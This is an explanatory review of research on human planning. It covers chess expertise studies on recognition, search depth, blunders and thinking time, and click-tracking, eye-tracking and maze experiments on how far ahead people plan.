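The researchers estimate that the familiar solution made players perform like people rated about 600 points lower. Someone rated that much lower would normally score only about 3% against them. The estimate is rough because it comes from matching percentages such as 50% and 63%. The two scores of 0% show only that neither group found the answer.

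In a second experiment, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (*Why good thoughts block better ones*, 2008) tracked players' eye movements. The players said they were searching for a better solution, but they kept looking at squares relevant to the one they had already found.

These players had just worked out a longer win than the one they missed, so a short planning horizon does not explain the mistake. They seem to have overlooked the first step of the better solution, an error similar to feature omission. The eye movements alone do not prove that attention caused the failure, because a player who keeps thinking about the familiar checkmate will naturally look at its squares.

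The Einstellung effect also depends on how good the familiar move is. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In a problem where the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 players in each group chose it. In three problems where it was a blunder, every expert avoided it. Experts may have thought the blunder through and seen that it failed, whereas a good move gave them less reason to keep looking.

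### Evidence for deeper search

The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that researchers had paid too much attention to recognition. In his view, chess skill depends on searching through possible moves, evaluating the resulting positions and general knowledge of the game. He pointed out that de Groot's groups of players were too small to detect differences in search. In his own research, he found that stronger players were better at judging positions, including ones they had only imagined.

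#### Counting backwards

Holding also tested the effect of making search harder. In *Counting backward during chess move choice* (Holding, 1989), skilled players analysed positions from games, sometimes while counting backwards, which was meant to interfere with their working memory (the memory that holds information while a person uses it). Counting made them look less far ahead, explore fewer branches, consider fewer moves and choose worse ones.

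This suggests that choosing good moves depends on working memory. Shallower search may not fully explain the worse moves, because counting may also have made it harder to recognise patterns or compare options. In the same experiment, players looked slightly further ahead and considered fewer alternatives when they could move the pieces as they analysed, but they did not choose reliably better moves. This makes it less certain that search depth was responsible for the worse moves.

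#### Easy and difficult positions

The relationship between skill and search also depends on the problem. Gobet describes a study by Pertti Saariluoma in which players had ten minutes to solve tactical positions. Masters considered an average of 52 positions and looked 5.1 moves ahead. Two stronger players, an international master and a grandmaster, considered only 23 positions and looked 3.6 moves ahead. Two people are not enough to show that search declines at the highest levels, but the result is a reason not to assume that better players always search more.

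The strongest players may have searched little because they did not need to. In de Groot's main position, a player with enough knowledge could tell that White was winning without looking more than nine moves ahead. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, therefore used more complex positions. They found that stronger players searched much deeper, faster and more widely than weaker ones. Strong masters' search figures were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies.

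Campitelli and Gobet concluded that earlier research had greatly underestimated how much experts can search, and that players rely on search or recognition depending on the task. As with the gem-collecting puzzles, players may plan less deeply simply because they find a problem easy. De Groot's results are therefore weak evidence about the limits of expert search.

### Playing faster

Another way to compare the two explanations is to give players less time. If recognition is fast and search is slow, a player who depends mainly on recognition should still play well.

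In 2004, the psychologist Bruce Burns compared players' ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings, a correlation of 0.9. Burns took this as evidence that differences in skill come largely from fast processes such as recognition. But players who search best when they have several minutes may also search best in a few seconds, so the correlation could be high even if search mattered a great deal.

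In 2007, Frenk van Harreveld, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Han van der Maas found that differences in skill predicted results less well when players had less time, both in online games and in world championship matches. They argued that slow processes, such as search, are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. However, hurried players may also make more careless mistakes, which would make results less predictable even if those mistakes had nothing to do with search.

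#### Blunders by grandmasters

In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess engine to find blunders by top grandmasters. They generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least one and a half pawns worse than the engine's choice. The same players had played slow games, rapid games and blindfold games, in which they could not see the position. Gobet reports the results in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, a reply to their study.

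| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Less than 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | About the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst considered the difference in blunders between slow and rapid games substantial, and took it as evidence that search matters. Gobet replied that players made only 36% more blunders in rapid games, even though they had less than a sixth of the time. He argued that the increase should have been larger if skill depended mainly on search.

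It is hard to say how large an increase in blunders a search theory should predict, because search depth shrinks proportionally less than the number of positions considered. If a player considers three options at every step, for example, considering a sixth as many positions reduces depth by only log 6 / log 3, or about 1.6 moves. A player who relied entirely on search might therefore make only a few more blunders. Gobet also notes that counting blunders misses the small errors that often decide games between top players.

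Players made slightly more blunders in the blindfold games than in the rapid games, but the difference was not statistically reliable. If grandmasters can play almost as well without seeing the board, recognition must also work on positions they imagine. Gobet cautions that the players may have chosen safer moves in the blindfold games, which would make blunders less likely.

Gobet and Herbert Simon had earlier studied matches in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played between four and eight strong opponents at once. His median performance, including some later matches, was 2682 Elo, which they considered a small drop in strength given how little time he had for each game. Kasparov could still search during these games, so the results show only that he could play very well with less search.

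#### Why time limits affect both processes

A time limit reduces the time for recognition as well as search, so it does not isolate the effect of search. In Gobet's Swiss experiment, even masters spent more than a minute assessing the position and noting threats and possible moves before they began to search. A player with less than 30 seconds per move would have to shorten this stage too. Thinking aloud probably slowed the players down, but they would still need some time for this stage if they thought silently.

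Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, argue that players recognise patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one on the board. A player with less time will imagine fewer positions, and so have fewer chances to recognise a useful pattern. Both theories therefore predict that players make worse moves under time pressure, and differ only in how large a decline they predict.

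An experiment could reduce this overlap by giving players a list of the main threats and plausible moves before starting the clock. If a time limit still made weaker or stronger players choose much worse moves, slow recognition at the start would be a less likely explanation.

### What players leave unsaid

Most estimates of search in chess come from what players say, so they leave out anything players cannot or do not describe. Chase and Simon thought players perceive the board too quickly to describe the process accurately. A master may say a move looks good without being able to explain which pattern suggested it. Verbal reports can therefore include the first few candidate moves without any sign of what prompted them.

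Players may also search silently. One of Gobet's Swiss experts worried that his opponent might take a pawn, then said, without explaining why, that this was not dangerous after all. He may have recognised that the capture was harmless, or he may have worked through several replies. The transcript does not show which.

Speech also limits how many positions a player can report. The same expert mentioned 52 positions in 13 minutes, or four per minute, and only two of the 48 Swiss players mentioned more than eight per minute. Gobet suggests that people may be unable to examine positions much faster than this, although they may also be unable to describe them any faster. Campitelli and Gobet later found much higher search rates, which makes a fixed limit of eight per minute less plausible.

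A transcript doesn't show clearly where recognition ends and search begins. De Groot found it difficult to say when a player had stopped listing possible moves and started to analyse them. Studies that compare search depth across skill levels depend on researchers making this judgement consistently.

### Combining recognition and search

Researchers on both sides accept that players need knowledge as well as search, and the most developed proposals explain how the two work together. In Gobet and Simon's template theory, frequently used chunks grow into larger patterns called templates. A template has a fixed core and slots that can hold details of the current position, such as where a particular piece stands. It can also bring to mind possible moves, plans and a judgement of who is better.

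Knowledge of patterns can make a player's search longer or shorter. If a pattern brings a sequence of moves to mind, the player can imagine several steps with little effort and continue from there. If the player recognizes from a pattern that a position is winning, there is no need to look further. The longest line in Gobet's experiment, 23 moves, came from a Class A player. Gobet suggests that the player kept going because he could not judge the positions along the way, and stopped only when he reached a very simple ending.

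The theory could explain why search might increase with skill and then decrease. Gobet proposes that players first learn which moves go with which patterns, which helps them search deeper, and that they later learn reliable evaluations, which lets them stop sooner. But a theory that allows search to either increase or decrease is difficult to test unless it also predicts when each effect will be stronger.

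Gobet's computer model SEARCH makes more exact predictions. It combines pattern recognition with search and assumes that imagined positions become less clear as the player looks further ahead. At about grandmaster level, with 150,000 chunks, templates supply 62% of candidate moves, smaller chunks 23%, and rules of thumb 15%. Average search depth in the model follows a power function of skill, so it cannot rise and then fall. The model is therefore inconsistent with Gobet's explanation of why the very best players might search less.

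Researchers could test these predictions by giving masters and grandmasters the same positions, arranged from easy to difficult, and separately measuring how well each player evaluates positions at a glance. If good evaluations allow players to stop early, those who judge positions best should search less than equally rated players in easy positions. In difficult positions, where quick judgements are less reliable, they should search at least as deeply as those players. The four-in-a-row training results, in which planning depth increased as feature omissions fell, are compatible with this account, but players in that experiment were far from the level at which Gobet expects search to decline.

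## Records of online and tournament chess

Laboratory studies of chess have tested a few dozen players at a time. Websites and tournament organisers have recorded many millions of games, often with the time each player spent on every move. Researchers can use these records to study patterns in players' mistakes, including how far ahead a player needed to look to avoid them. But the records don't show what the players were thinking, and nobody assigned the positions or time limits at random.

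### Measuring a mistake

The usual measure of a mistake is the engine's value for its own best move minus its value for the move the player made. Engines traditionally give these values in pawns, so a loss of 1.0 is about as bad as giving away a pawn. The main weakness of this measure, as Ismail (2022) points out in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, is that the same loss matters much less in a position that is already winning.

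Converting pawns into expected results reduces this problem. Regan (2015), in *Depth of Satisficing*, describes how players' average score, counting a draw as half a win, rises with the engine's value v along the curve

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−av)),

where a depends on the engine's scale. If a is 1, a player who slips from 0 to −1 reduces their expected score from 0.50 to 0.27. A player who slips from +6 to +5 loses less than half a percentage point.

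Even a perfect engine's evaluations would not always be a fair measure of people's moves, because they are calculated as if an engine will also play the rest of the game. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help* (2026) compares an engine playing at a rating of 1500 with people of almost the same rating on the website Lichess. The engine turned advantages into wins more reliably than the people did.

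Suppose a player can choose between a move that wins only if they then find five precise moves in a row, and a simpler move that keeps a smaller advantage. If they have a 90% chance of finding each precise move, they will find all five only 59% of the time. If the simpler move wins 75% of the time, it is the better choice for this player, although the engine counts it as a mistake.

A player may also choose an inferior move because it is difficult to answer. Ismail calculated that, by the engine's evaluation, Bobby Fischer's moves lost him an average of 0.75 points per game in elite competition, compared with 0.66 for Magnus Carlsen. The two scored the same on a measure that also includes results, and Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more errors. However, the comparison does not adjust for opponents' strength, so Fischer may simply have faced weaker players.

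### What makes a blunder likely

Anderson and colleagues used a six-piece tablebase instead of relying on an engine's judgement. They took endgame positions from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million games from international tournaments. They left out positions that were already lost, since no move could make the result worse. This gave them 24.6 million decisions from the amateur games and 880,000 from the tournaments. For their analysis of time, they used amateur games in which each player had three minutes for the whole game.

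Their main measure of difficulty is the proportion of legal moves that are blunders, which they call blunder potential. If eight of ten legal moves throw away a win or a draw, the blunder potential is 0.8. A simple model of the player gives each safe move c times the weight of each blunder, so with a blunder potential of β, the chance of a blunder is

β / [c − (c − 1)β].

The model fit best with c at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. At a blunder potential of 0.8, it predicts that amateurs blunder 21% of the time and tournament players 4%.

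Difficulty affected how often players blundered more than large differences in skill did. Raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased amateurs' blunders more than lowering their rating by 600 points did. Elite players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. Extra time made little difference once a player had more than about ten seconds left.

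The researchers then tried to predict whether a player would blunder, using equal numbers of blunders and safe moves.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

Skill looks like a weak predictor here partly because the positions vary so much. When the researchers compared different players in exactly the same position, predictions based on the player's rating alone were correct 62% of the time, and those based on the time left were correct 54% of the time.

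Blunder potential does not favour either explanation of people's mistakes, because a position with eight bad moves out of ten is dangerous both for a player who looks only one move ahead and for a player who overlooks a pattern.

In positions with only one safe move, players blundered more often when few of the opponent's replies would punish the mistake. To reject a bad move, a player has to look ahead and find one of those few replies. But in positions where only one move was a blunder, players blundered less often when few replies would punish it, and the researchers could not explain why. Information about later moves did not improve their predictions.

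In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The stronger players had a forced win and could not lose, so they were not taking a risk to make the game harder for the opponent. Perhaps they relied on a familiar rule that was wrong there, as in the Einstellung effect, but the study did not test this.

### How deep the refutation lies

A more direct test of the planning horizon measures how deep an engine must search before it rejects a player's mistake. Regan illustrates this with a game from the 2008 world championship match, in which Vladimir Kramnik made a losing capture against Viswanathan Anand. At search depths of 9 to 14, counting each side's moves separately, the engine Stockfish rated the capture as good for Kramnik. At depth 15 it judged the capture a mistake, because of a knight move by Anand that made one of Anand's pawns unstoppable. Regan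 and his colleague Tamal Biswas would therefore say that Kramnik looked no deeper than 14. They call this number the depth of satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that seems good enough.

Many mistakes are not the engine's first choice at any depth, so Regan and Biswas also averaged over large numbers of moves. They took mistakes whose value falls as the engine searches deeper and compared them with the best moves in the same positions. On average, the engine rates the mistakes higher at shallow depths and the best moves higher at greater depths. The depth where the two averages cross is a depth estimate for the whole group of players.

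In tournament games from 2010 to 2014, this depth rose steadily with rating, from close to zero for novices to barely above 10 for the best players in the world. It was lower in moves 26 to 40, when players are often short of time, than in moves 9 to 25. In *Measuring level-K reasoning, satisficing, and human error in game-play data*, Biswas and Regan (2016) emphasise that they could distinguish players of different strength using only the players' mistakes. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) report that Chang and Lane found a similar pattern in blitz games, where stronger players' blunders tended to require deeper calculation to detect.

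We would expect these results if stronger players looked further ahead, but better perception could also produce them. Suppose half of all tempting mistakes have a refutation at depth 2 and half at depth 12, and no player sees the deeper ones. A player who overlooks 40% of the shallow refutations will make mistakes with an average depth of 9.1. A player who overlooks only 5% of them will have an average of 11.5, although both players look equally far ahead.

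The players in each game also had nearly equal ratings, so stronger players faced stronger opponents, who probably set deeper traps and left fewer shallow ones.

The engine's depth also differs from the number of moves a person needs to imagine. Anand's knight move was the twelfth in its sequence, counting Kramnik's capture as the first, but Stockfish rejected the capture only at depth 15. A person who recognised the danger of the pawn might have stopped calculating at the twelfth move, or earlier.

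Regan first tried to estimate each player's typical search depth along with two other measures of skill. The fitting method found many competing solutions, and the estimated depth often drifted towards zero however strong the players were. He now thinks depth depends mainly on the position, because players stop searching when a move seems satisfactory. Kramnik's capture still looked good at several successive search depths, which would have given him a reason to stop.

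Good moves that look bad at first are also hard to find. Regan reports that players rated about 2700 found the best move 70% of the time when its value rose little with deeper search, but only 30% of the time when it rose a lot. The players may have dismissed the move at first sight, or considered it but stopped calculating too soon.

Researchers could test perception in the same records by comparing refutations at the same depth that differ in how easy they are to notice. For example, players might overlook a bishop's move across the whole board more often than a move to a neighbouring square, which a difference in planning horizon would not explain.

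### Thinking longer where it pays

If players can adjust how far they look ahead, they should think longer when doing so is more likely to improve their move. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this with 12.5 million Lichess games. For each position, they found the move that Stockfish preferred after searching to depth 1 and the best move it found with a search to depth 15. They then used the deeper search to value both moves:

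benefit of thinking = value of the deep choice − value of the shallow choice.

The values are estimated chances of winning. If the shallow choice gives a 50% chance and the deep choice gives 65%, the benefit is 0.15. If both searches select the same move, the benefit is zero.

Players took longer when the benefit was greater, under all eleven time limits. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds.

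The relationship was modestly stronger among higher-rated players. To check that a shallow engine search did not simply resemble strong players' first impressions, the researchers replaced it with a model that imitates weaker players and found the same pattern. Within individual games, the correlation between benefit and thinking time was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes.

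Players cannot know how much thinking will help until they have done it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. This calculation assumes that the player starts with a rough value for each move and knows how uncertain it is. Suppose two moves seem to have winning chances of 60% and 55%. If both estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, choosing after finding the true values would improve the player's chances by about 3.5 points on average. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the improvement is almost zero, because the second move is very unlikely to be better.

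This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even in positions where deeper search would not have changed the move, players thought longer when the expected benefit was high. However, the calculation still uses the deep search to set the size of the uncertainty, so it assumes that players somehow know which of their first impressions are unreliable.

Thinking also uses up time that a player may need later. The researchers estimated how much this hurts the chance of winning by comparing how often players with similar positions but different amounts of time left went on to win. The harm grew faster than the time spent, and it was greater when less time was left. Real players broadly behaved like a player who balances this harm against the benefit of thinking. But they adjusted less to the time left than such a player would, and were slowest in the middle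 of the game.

These results suggest that people have some sense of when to think, but they don't show that people use the extra time to look further ahead. Positions where deep and shallow searches disagree may also contain more patterns to recognise. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) looked at whether the extra time improves people's moves. They compared more than 12,000 decisions in each of two common positions, one where deeper search had no benefit and one where the benefit was about 0.15.

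In games with longer time limits, people thought longer in both positions but chose better moves only in the second. The improvement levelled off as time limits increased and was largest for weaker players. However, Anderson and colleagues had found that extra time reduced blunders proportionally more for stronger players, and two positions are too few to settle which group generally gains more.

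### Why slow moves are often worse

Economists have studied the same decision as a problem of when to stop gathering information. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves by professionals and found that players were less likely to choose the engine's best move when they took longer.

In slow games, players were 2.3 percentage points less likely to choose the best move for each additional minute they spent on a move. The drop was still 1.8 points after the researchers adjusted for the time left, the complexity of the position and the gap between the best two moves. In blitz, the adjusted drop was 55 points per minute, or about 9 points for every ten seconds.

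This does not mean that thinking makes moves worse. In their earlier working paper, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), the researchers explain the result with a drift-diffusion model, in which a player gathers noisy evidence until it favours one move strongly enough. For two moves, the evidence at time t is

Z(t) = δt + αB(t),

where δ is how quickly evidence for the better move builds up, B(t) is random variation and α is its size. The player chooses the better move if Z reaches b, and the worse one if it reaches −b.

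Let α and b both be 1. In a clear position with a δ of 2, the player chooses correctly 98% of the time and takes 0.48 units of time on average. In an unclear position with a δ of 0.5, the player chooses correctly 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units on average. The slower decisions are less accurate because they are harder, but stopping sooner in the unclear position would make the player less accurate still.

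Anderson and colleagues also found more blunders after longer thought, even among players in exactly the same position. The difficulty may therefore lie partly with the player, since someone who does not recognise the right move at once has to search for it and may fail.

Comparing the same players under different time limits gives a better idea of what extra time does. Vidulich and Tsang used two years of a Dutch tournament in which 20 grandmasters played the same opponents in slow games, with about three minutes per move, and in blitz, with 7.5 seconds. The grandmasters' average loss per move rose from 0.20 pawns in the slow games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 did worse. The researchers conclude that deliberation matters even for elite players. As in the laboratory, however, a shorter limit leaves less time for recognition as well as search.

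### Clocks, opponents and preparation

The time left on a player's clock depends on their earlier decisions. A player in a difficult game uses more time and then faces hard positions with little left, so in a simple comparison, mistakes caused by the position may seem to be caused by time pressure. In the 2022 working paper, players with more time left chose the best move less often, but the relationship reversed once the researchers adjusted for difficulty and for the time spent on the move. Online players also choose their time limit, and those who choose longer games may be more patient or more careful.

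Websites and tournaments often match players of similar strength, so strong players face harder positions than weak players do. The gap between their error rates therefore understates how much better strong players would do in the same positions. Sunde and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing moves by the same player within the same game, but such comparisons cannot explain differences between strong and weak players.

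A move memorised in preparation can look like quick, accurate thinking. Sunde and colleagues left out each player's first 15 moves, and Russek and colleagues roughly the first seven. Professionals may remember more than 15 moves of a familiar opening, which would add some fast, accurate moves to the data. But memory is unlikely to explain the whole result, since accuracy fell steadily from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest.

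### Predicting human moves

A model can also learn to predict people's moves directly from their games. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen, Jon Kleinberg and Ashton Anderson introduced Maia, a neural network trained to imitate Lichess players at different skill levels. Ordinary chess engines predict such players' moves poorly. Russek and colleagues cite the Maia study's finding that Stockfish predicted only 35% to 40% of human moves.

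Maia predicts a move from the current position without searching ahead, but this does not mean that people choose their moves the same way. Suppose players rated 1500 often take a pawn they should leave alone. Maia can learn to predict the capture whether the players failed to look three moves ahead or overlooked the bishop guarding the pawn, because the recorded move is the same in both cases.

Sunde and colleagues used Maia to estimate how difficult a position would seem to a person, as an alternative to counting how many positions an engine must search. In their review of planning research, Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a related use of neural networks in four-in-a-row. Researchers found positions where a network predicted people's moves better than the planning model did, and used them to identify mechanisms that the model lacked, including a bias in people's opening moves. Kuperwajs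 and colleagues also say that no theory yet describes human planning in chess step by step.

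## Clicks, gaze and brain activity during planning

A game record shows which move a player chose, but not which moves they considered first. Even in a small task, many different plans can lead to the same choice. For example, if a player makes three moves and has eight possible routes, there can be more than 2.7 billion sequences in which to examine the places along the way. Researchers have little chance of identifying the sequence someone used from their choices alone.

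In process tracing, researchers record what people open, look at or imagine before they choose. Thinking aloud is the oldest method, but chess players leave much of their thinking unsaid, so newer methods record mouse clicks, eye movements or brain activity.

### Clicking to look ahead

In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues asked people to plan three-move routes by clicking. Each place on a route was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, all equally likely. These values were hidden, but a player could click on any place to reveal its value, which deducted 1 point. The player could stop clicking at any time and choose a route. Each click stands for one step of planning, in which a person imagines a place and judges how good it would be to go there.

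The researchers analysed the clicks of 51 people, who solved 30 problems each. Participants chose the best route, given the values they had revealed, 98.6% of the time. But they averaged only 6.5 points per problem, about 70% of what the best clicking strategy would have earned. They lost points mainly because of which values they revealed and when they stopped revealing them.

### When to stop planning

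In the resource-rational model of this task, each act of planning is itself a choice. Let b be what the player knows so far, and R(b) the expected total of the route that currently looks best. If each click costs λ, the value of being in this position is

V(b) = max[R(b), −λ + expected V(b′)],

where b′ is what the player will know after the best available click. The player stops when another click is no longer worth its cost.

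Suppose the player has revealed a whole route worth 10 points. The revealed values on a second route add up to 5, and its last place is still hidden, so its total could be −5, 0, 10 or 15. Only a total of 15 would change the player's choice, and switching routes would then gain 5 points. Clicking to reveal the last place improves the result by ¼ × 5 = 1.25 points on average, which is more than the 1-point fee, so the player should click. If clicking also took effort worth half a point, the player should stop.

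A click can also be worthwhile because of the clicks that may follow it. Suppose the best known route is worth 20 points, and another begins with a 10 followed by two hidden places. One more click can raise the second route's expected total to at most 20, so it cannot improve the choice on its own. But if it reveals a 5 or a 10, a second click might bring the total to 25 or 30. With a fee of half a point per click, this plan gains 0.5 points on average. A myopic rule would miss this gain because it treats every click as the last, the same simplification that the knowledge gradient rule makes in bandit tasks.

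### Adapting to where the rewards are

The same group later ran four larger experiments. In the first three, players had to wait three seconds for each click instead of losing a point. In the first two, players could open only places next to the start or next to a place they had already opened.

The first experiment had 95 participants and used the same four values everywhere. The best strategy was close to best-first search, and 82% of people's clicks followed that rule, compared with 52% of random clicks. People earned 0.92 points less per problem than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. The resource-rational model fitted 45 participants best, a version of best-first search fitted 41, and other models fitted the remaining nine.

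In the second experiment, 298 people chose among four routes of five steps each. The researchers varied where the large gains and losses could be, and in each version a different simple rule came close to the best strategy.

| Position of the large values | Rule close to the best strategy |
|---|---|
| First place on each route | Breadth-first: open the nearest places on all the routes |
| Anywhere | Best-first: extend the route that looks best |
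| Last place on each route | Depth-first: follow one route to its end before trying another |

Participants' clicks depended on where the large values were. When the large values were at the end, participants clicked past small losses to reach them. A fixed planning horizon of one or two steps cannot explain this. However, participants had to pass a quiz that asked where the largest rewards could be, so they already knew it was worth looking far ahead.

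In the third experiment, 291 participants could open places in any order. When the largest values were at the end, people most often started there and worked backwards. When all places had the same range of values, they preferred to work forwards. They made 92% of their clicks on places they could reach through one they had already opened, compared with 76% for the best strategy. This preference reduced their performance only slightly.

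In the last experiment, 93 people planned road trips and typed in city names to see hotel prices. They again worked mostly forwards, and were more likely to skip ahead when doing so was more useful. Breadth-first search predicted their searches better than the resource-rational model did, until the researchers added a preference for working forwards to the models.

Across the four experiments, the resource-rational model predicted people's searches better than flexible combinations of simple rules in seven of eight environments. But people were not ideal planners even by this standard. When deciding whether to stop, they paid too little attention to how much better the best route was than the second best. In the earlier study by Callaway and colleagues, 28% of people's departures from the best strategy came from stopping too early, 6% from stopping too late, and the rest from opening a different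 place.

### When looking ahead costs more

A short planning horizon could be the best choice for someone who finds it hard to think about distant steps. Felso (2024) tested this idea in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People’s Subjective Planning Costs*, using a click task in which the largest values were at the end. Places one step away were worth plus or minus 2 or 4 points, while those three steps away were worth plus or minus 24 or 48.

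Felso's model gives each person several costs of planning. One is the depth cost, which is a personal weight multiplied by the number of steps to the place being opened. When everything is hidden, opening a final place improves the result by an average of (24 + 48)/4 = 18 points, because the player can take that route if the value is positive and another if it is negative. Opening a first place improves it by only (2 + 4)/4 = 1.5 points. For someone with a depth weight of 7, the depth costs of these clicks are 21 and 7 points. Neither click is worthwhile, so this person's best strategy is to choose a route without opening any place.

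But a depth cost does not easily explain why some people open only the nearest places. If its weight is low enough to make opening a first place worthwhile, opening a final place is worth much more. This behaviour needs another explanation, such as the model's separate cost for skipping ahead.

Felso fitted the model to 122 people. A version with five costs, including one for moving the mouse further, fitted the group best overall. When Felso allowed different models for different people, a model with only the mouse cost best explained the behavior of about 19% of them, and a model with only the depth cost best explained less than 2%. Some people who seemed short-sighted may therefore have been avoiding mouse movements.

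In a second experiment, Felso made 335 people wait after each click, with longer waits for distant places in some groups. Participants opened fewer final places when looking ahead took longer. Using their clicks, the method classified the extra cost of depth as high or low with 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In a third study of about 700 people, the fitted costs did not predict participants' answers to questionnaires about planning and mental health.

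A general objection to resource-rational models is that a researcher who can choose the costs freely can make almost any behaviour look rational. If someone never clicks, the researcher can assume that clicking has a high cost for them, and if someone stops early when the fee is 1 point, the researcher can add a cost for effort. Felso acknowledges that different sets of costs can produce the same clicks. The waiting experiment partly answers the objection because the researcher set the costs in advance. It shows that people plan less far ahead when planning has a higher cost, but it doesn't show that effort explains short horizons when nobody imposes a cost.

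Felso's estimates also depend on the assumption that people value each click as if it were their last. In the four experiments above, a model with this assumption predicted people's clicks poorly. If someone clicks because a second click might be useful, the method may underestimate their costs. A stronger test would estimate a person's costs in one environment and use them, without further fitting, to predict that person's clicks in another.

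### Whether clicking is thinking

Clicking to reveal hidden values is a search for information, and may differ from thinking about a fully visible problem. Revealed values stay on the screen, so players do not need to remember them, and the display shows where every move leads. Each click also requires a three-second wait, whereas someone can imagine a chess move quickly but get it wrong. The click task may therefore show how people would plan if their memory were much better.

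The researchers who developed the task accept that it may change how people plan, but they point out that people's clicks resemble the strategies that other studies have inferred from choices. For example, people avoid looking beyond large losses, as in the pruning experiments. The researchers also think that the preference for working forwards is a habit from everyday planning, because people keep it even when the task does not reward it. But people may also click forwards because they are following the path their character will take.

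Clicks are better evidence of what people leave out than of what they use, because a player may ignore a value after opening it but cannot use one that was never opened.

In 2002, Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and two colleagues applied this reasoning to a bargaining game. Two players took turns making offers on how to divide a sum of money. They had up to three rounds to agree, and the sum shrank from $5.00 in the first round to $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third. To see the amounts, players had to open boxes on a computer screen with the mouse.

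A purely self-interested player can find the best first offer by working backwards. In the last round, the first player can keep almost all of the $1.25, so in the second round the other player must offer about $1.25 and can keep about the same. The first player should therefore open by offering about $1.25, but the average offer was more than $2. Players spent most of their time looking at the amount for the current round, and sometimes never opened the later boxes.

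The unopened boxes suggest that many players had not looked ahead at all, although a wish to be fair could also explain generous offers. But offers remained too high even when people knew they were playing against a self-interested computer program. After brief instruction in working backwards, people opened the later boxes and made offers much closer to $1.25, so their short horizon was not a fixed limit. Misperception is an unlikely explanation, because the boxes showed plain amounts of money.

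### Gaze while finding a route

Eye tracking doesn't require hiding anything from the player. Seren Zhu and colleagues used it in 2022 to study people navigating virtual mazes towards a target that was visible only briefly. People took nearly optimal routes. In simpler mazes they looked more at the target's location, and in more complex ones more at the openings and obstacles that determined the route. Their gaze also moved rapidly along the path they were about to take, as if they were rehearsing it.

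This fits the four-in-a-row results, in which people tended to look at squares that the fitted model searched. However, people also look at a path to steer along it, and they can think about a place without looking at it. Long pauses are also ambiguous. In the maze search task, decision times suggested when people were planning, but not which rooms they were considering. Eye movements can also conflict with what people report, as when chess players who said they were looking for a new solution kept looking at squares from the old one.

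### Planning over a simplified maze

People may also leave things out before they begin to plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose which parts of a problem to include, and then plan as if the other parts did not exist. The value of a simplified picture c is

value of c = U(plan made with c) − number of obstacles in c,

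where U is how well the plan works in the real maze. Suppose ignoring one obstacle would lead the player into a detour costing 4 points, while ignoring another would make no difference to the route. If including an obstacle costs 1 point, the player should include the first and leave out the second.

In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they gave higher ratings to obstacles that the model was likely to include. The result was similar when the researchers hid the obstacles or asked about them before people moved, so people did not remember these obstacles only because they had gone past them.

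The researchers also designed mazes in which an important obstacle was far from the best route. After completing a maze, 78 people had to say which of two obstacles had been in it. They were more accurate and more confident about obstacles that the simplification model included. The researchers compared this model with ten other predictors, including visual cues and models of search through the whole maze. Leaving out the simplification model reduced the accuracy of the combined predictions more than leaving out any other predictor.

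This makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. Someone who cannot remember an obstacle may seem to have a perceptual limit, but may have seen it and decided it did not matter. The four-in-a-row model, by contrast, omits features at random, so it can omit even the most important pattern on the board. Researchers can separate the two explanations by checking whether omissions become rarer as an obstacle or pattern becomes more important. Memory is an indirect measure, however, because people may briefly consider an obstacle, decide it is irrelevant and then forget it.

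### Depth against breadth

A player who can examine only a few places has to choose between following a few routes a long way and comparing many routes over a short distance. Theories disagree about which strategy is better.

*Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe, 2021) favours searching deeply, except when good outcomes are rare and the player has few looks. In its model, the player has a fixed number of looks and must decide where to use them all before seeing any results. It is usually best to examine two options at each place and go as deep as the looks allow. Examining only one leaves the player with no choice to make, while examining three or more uses up the looks too soon. A later version with the same title (Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote, 2022) also generally favours depth when future rewards count for less.

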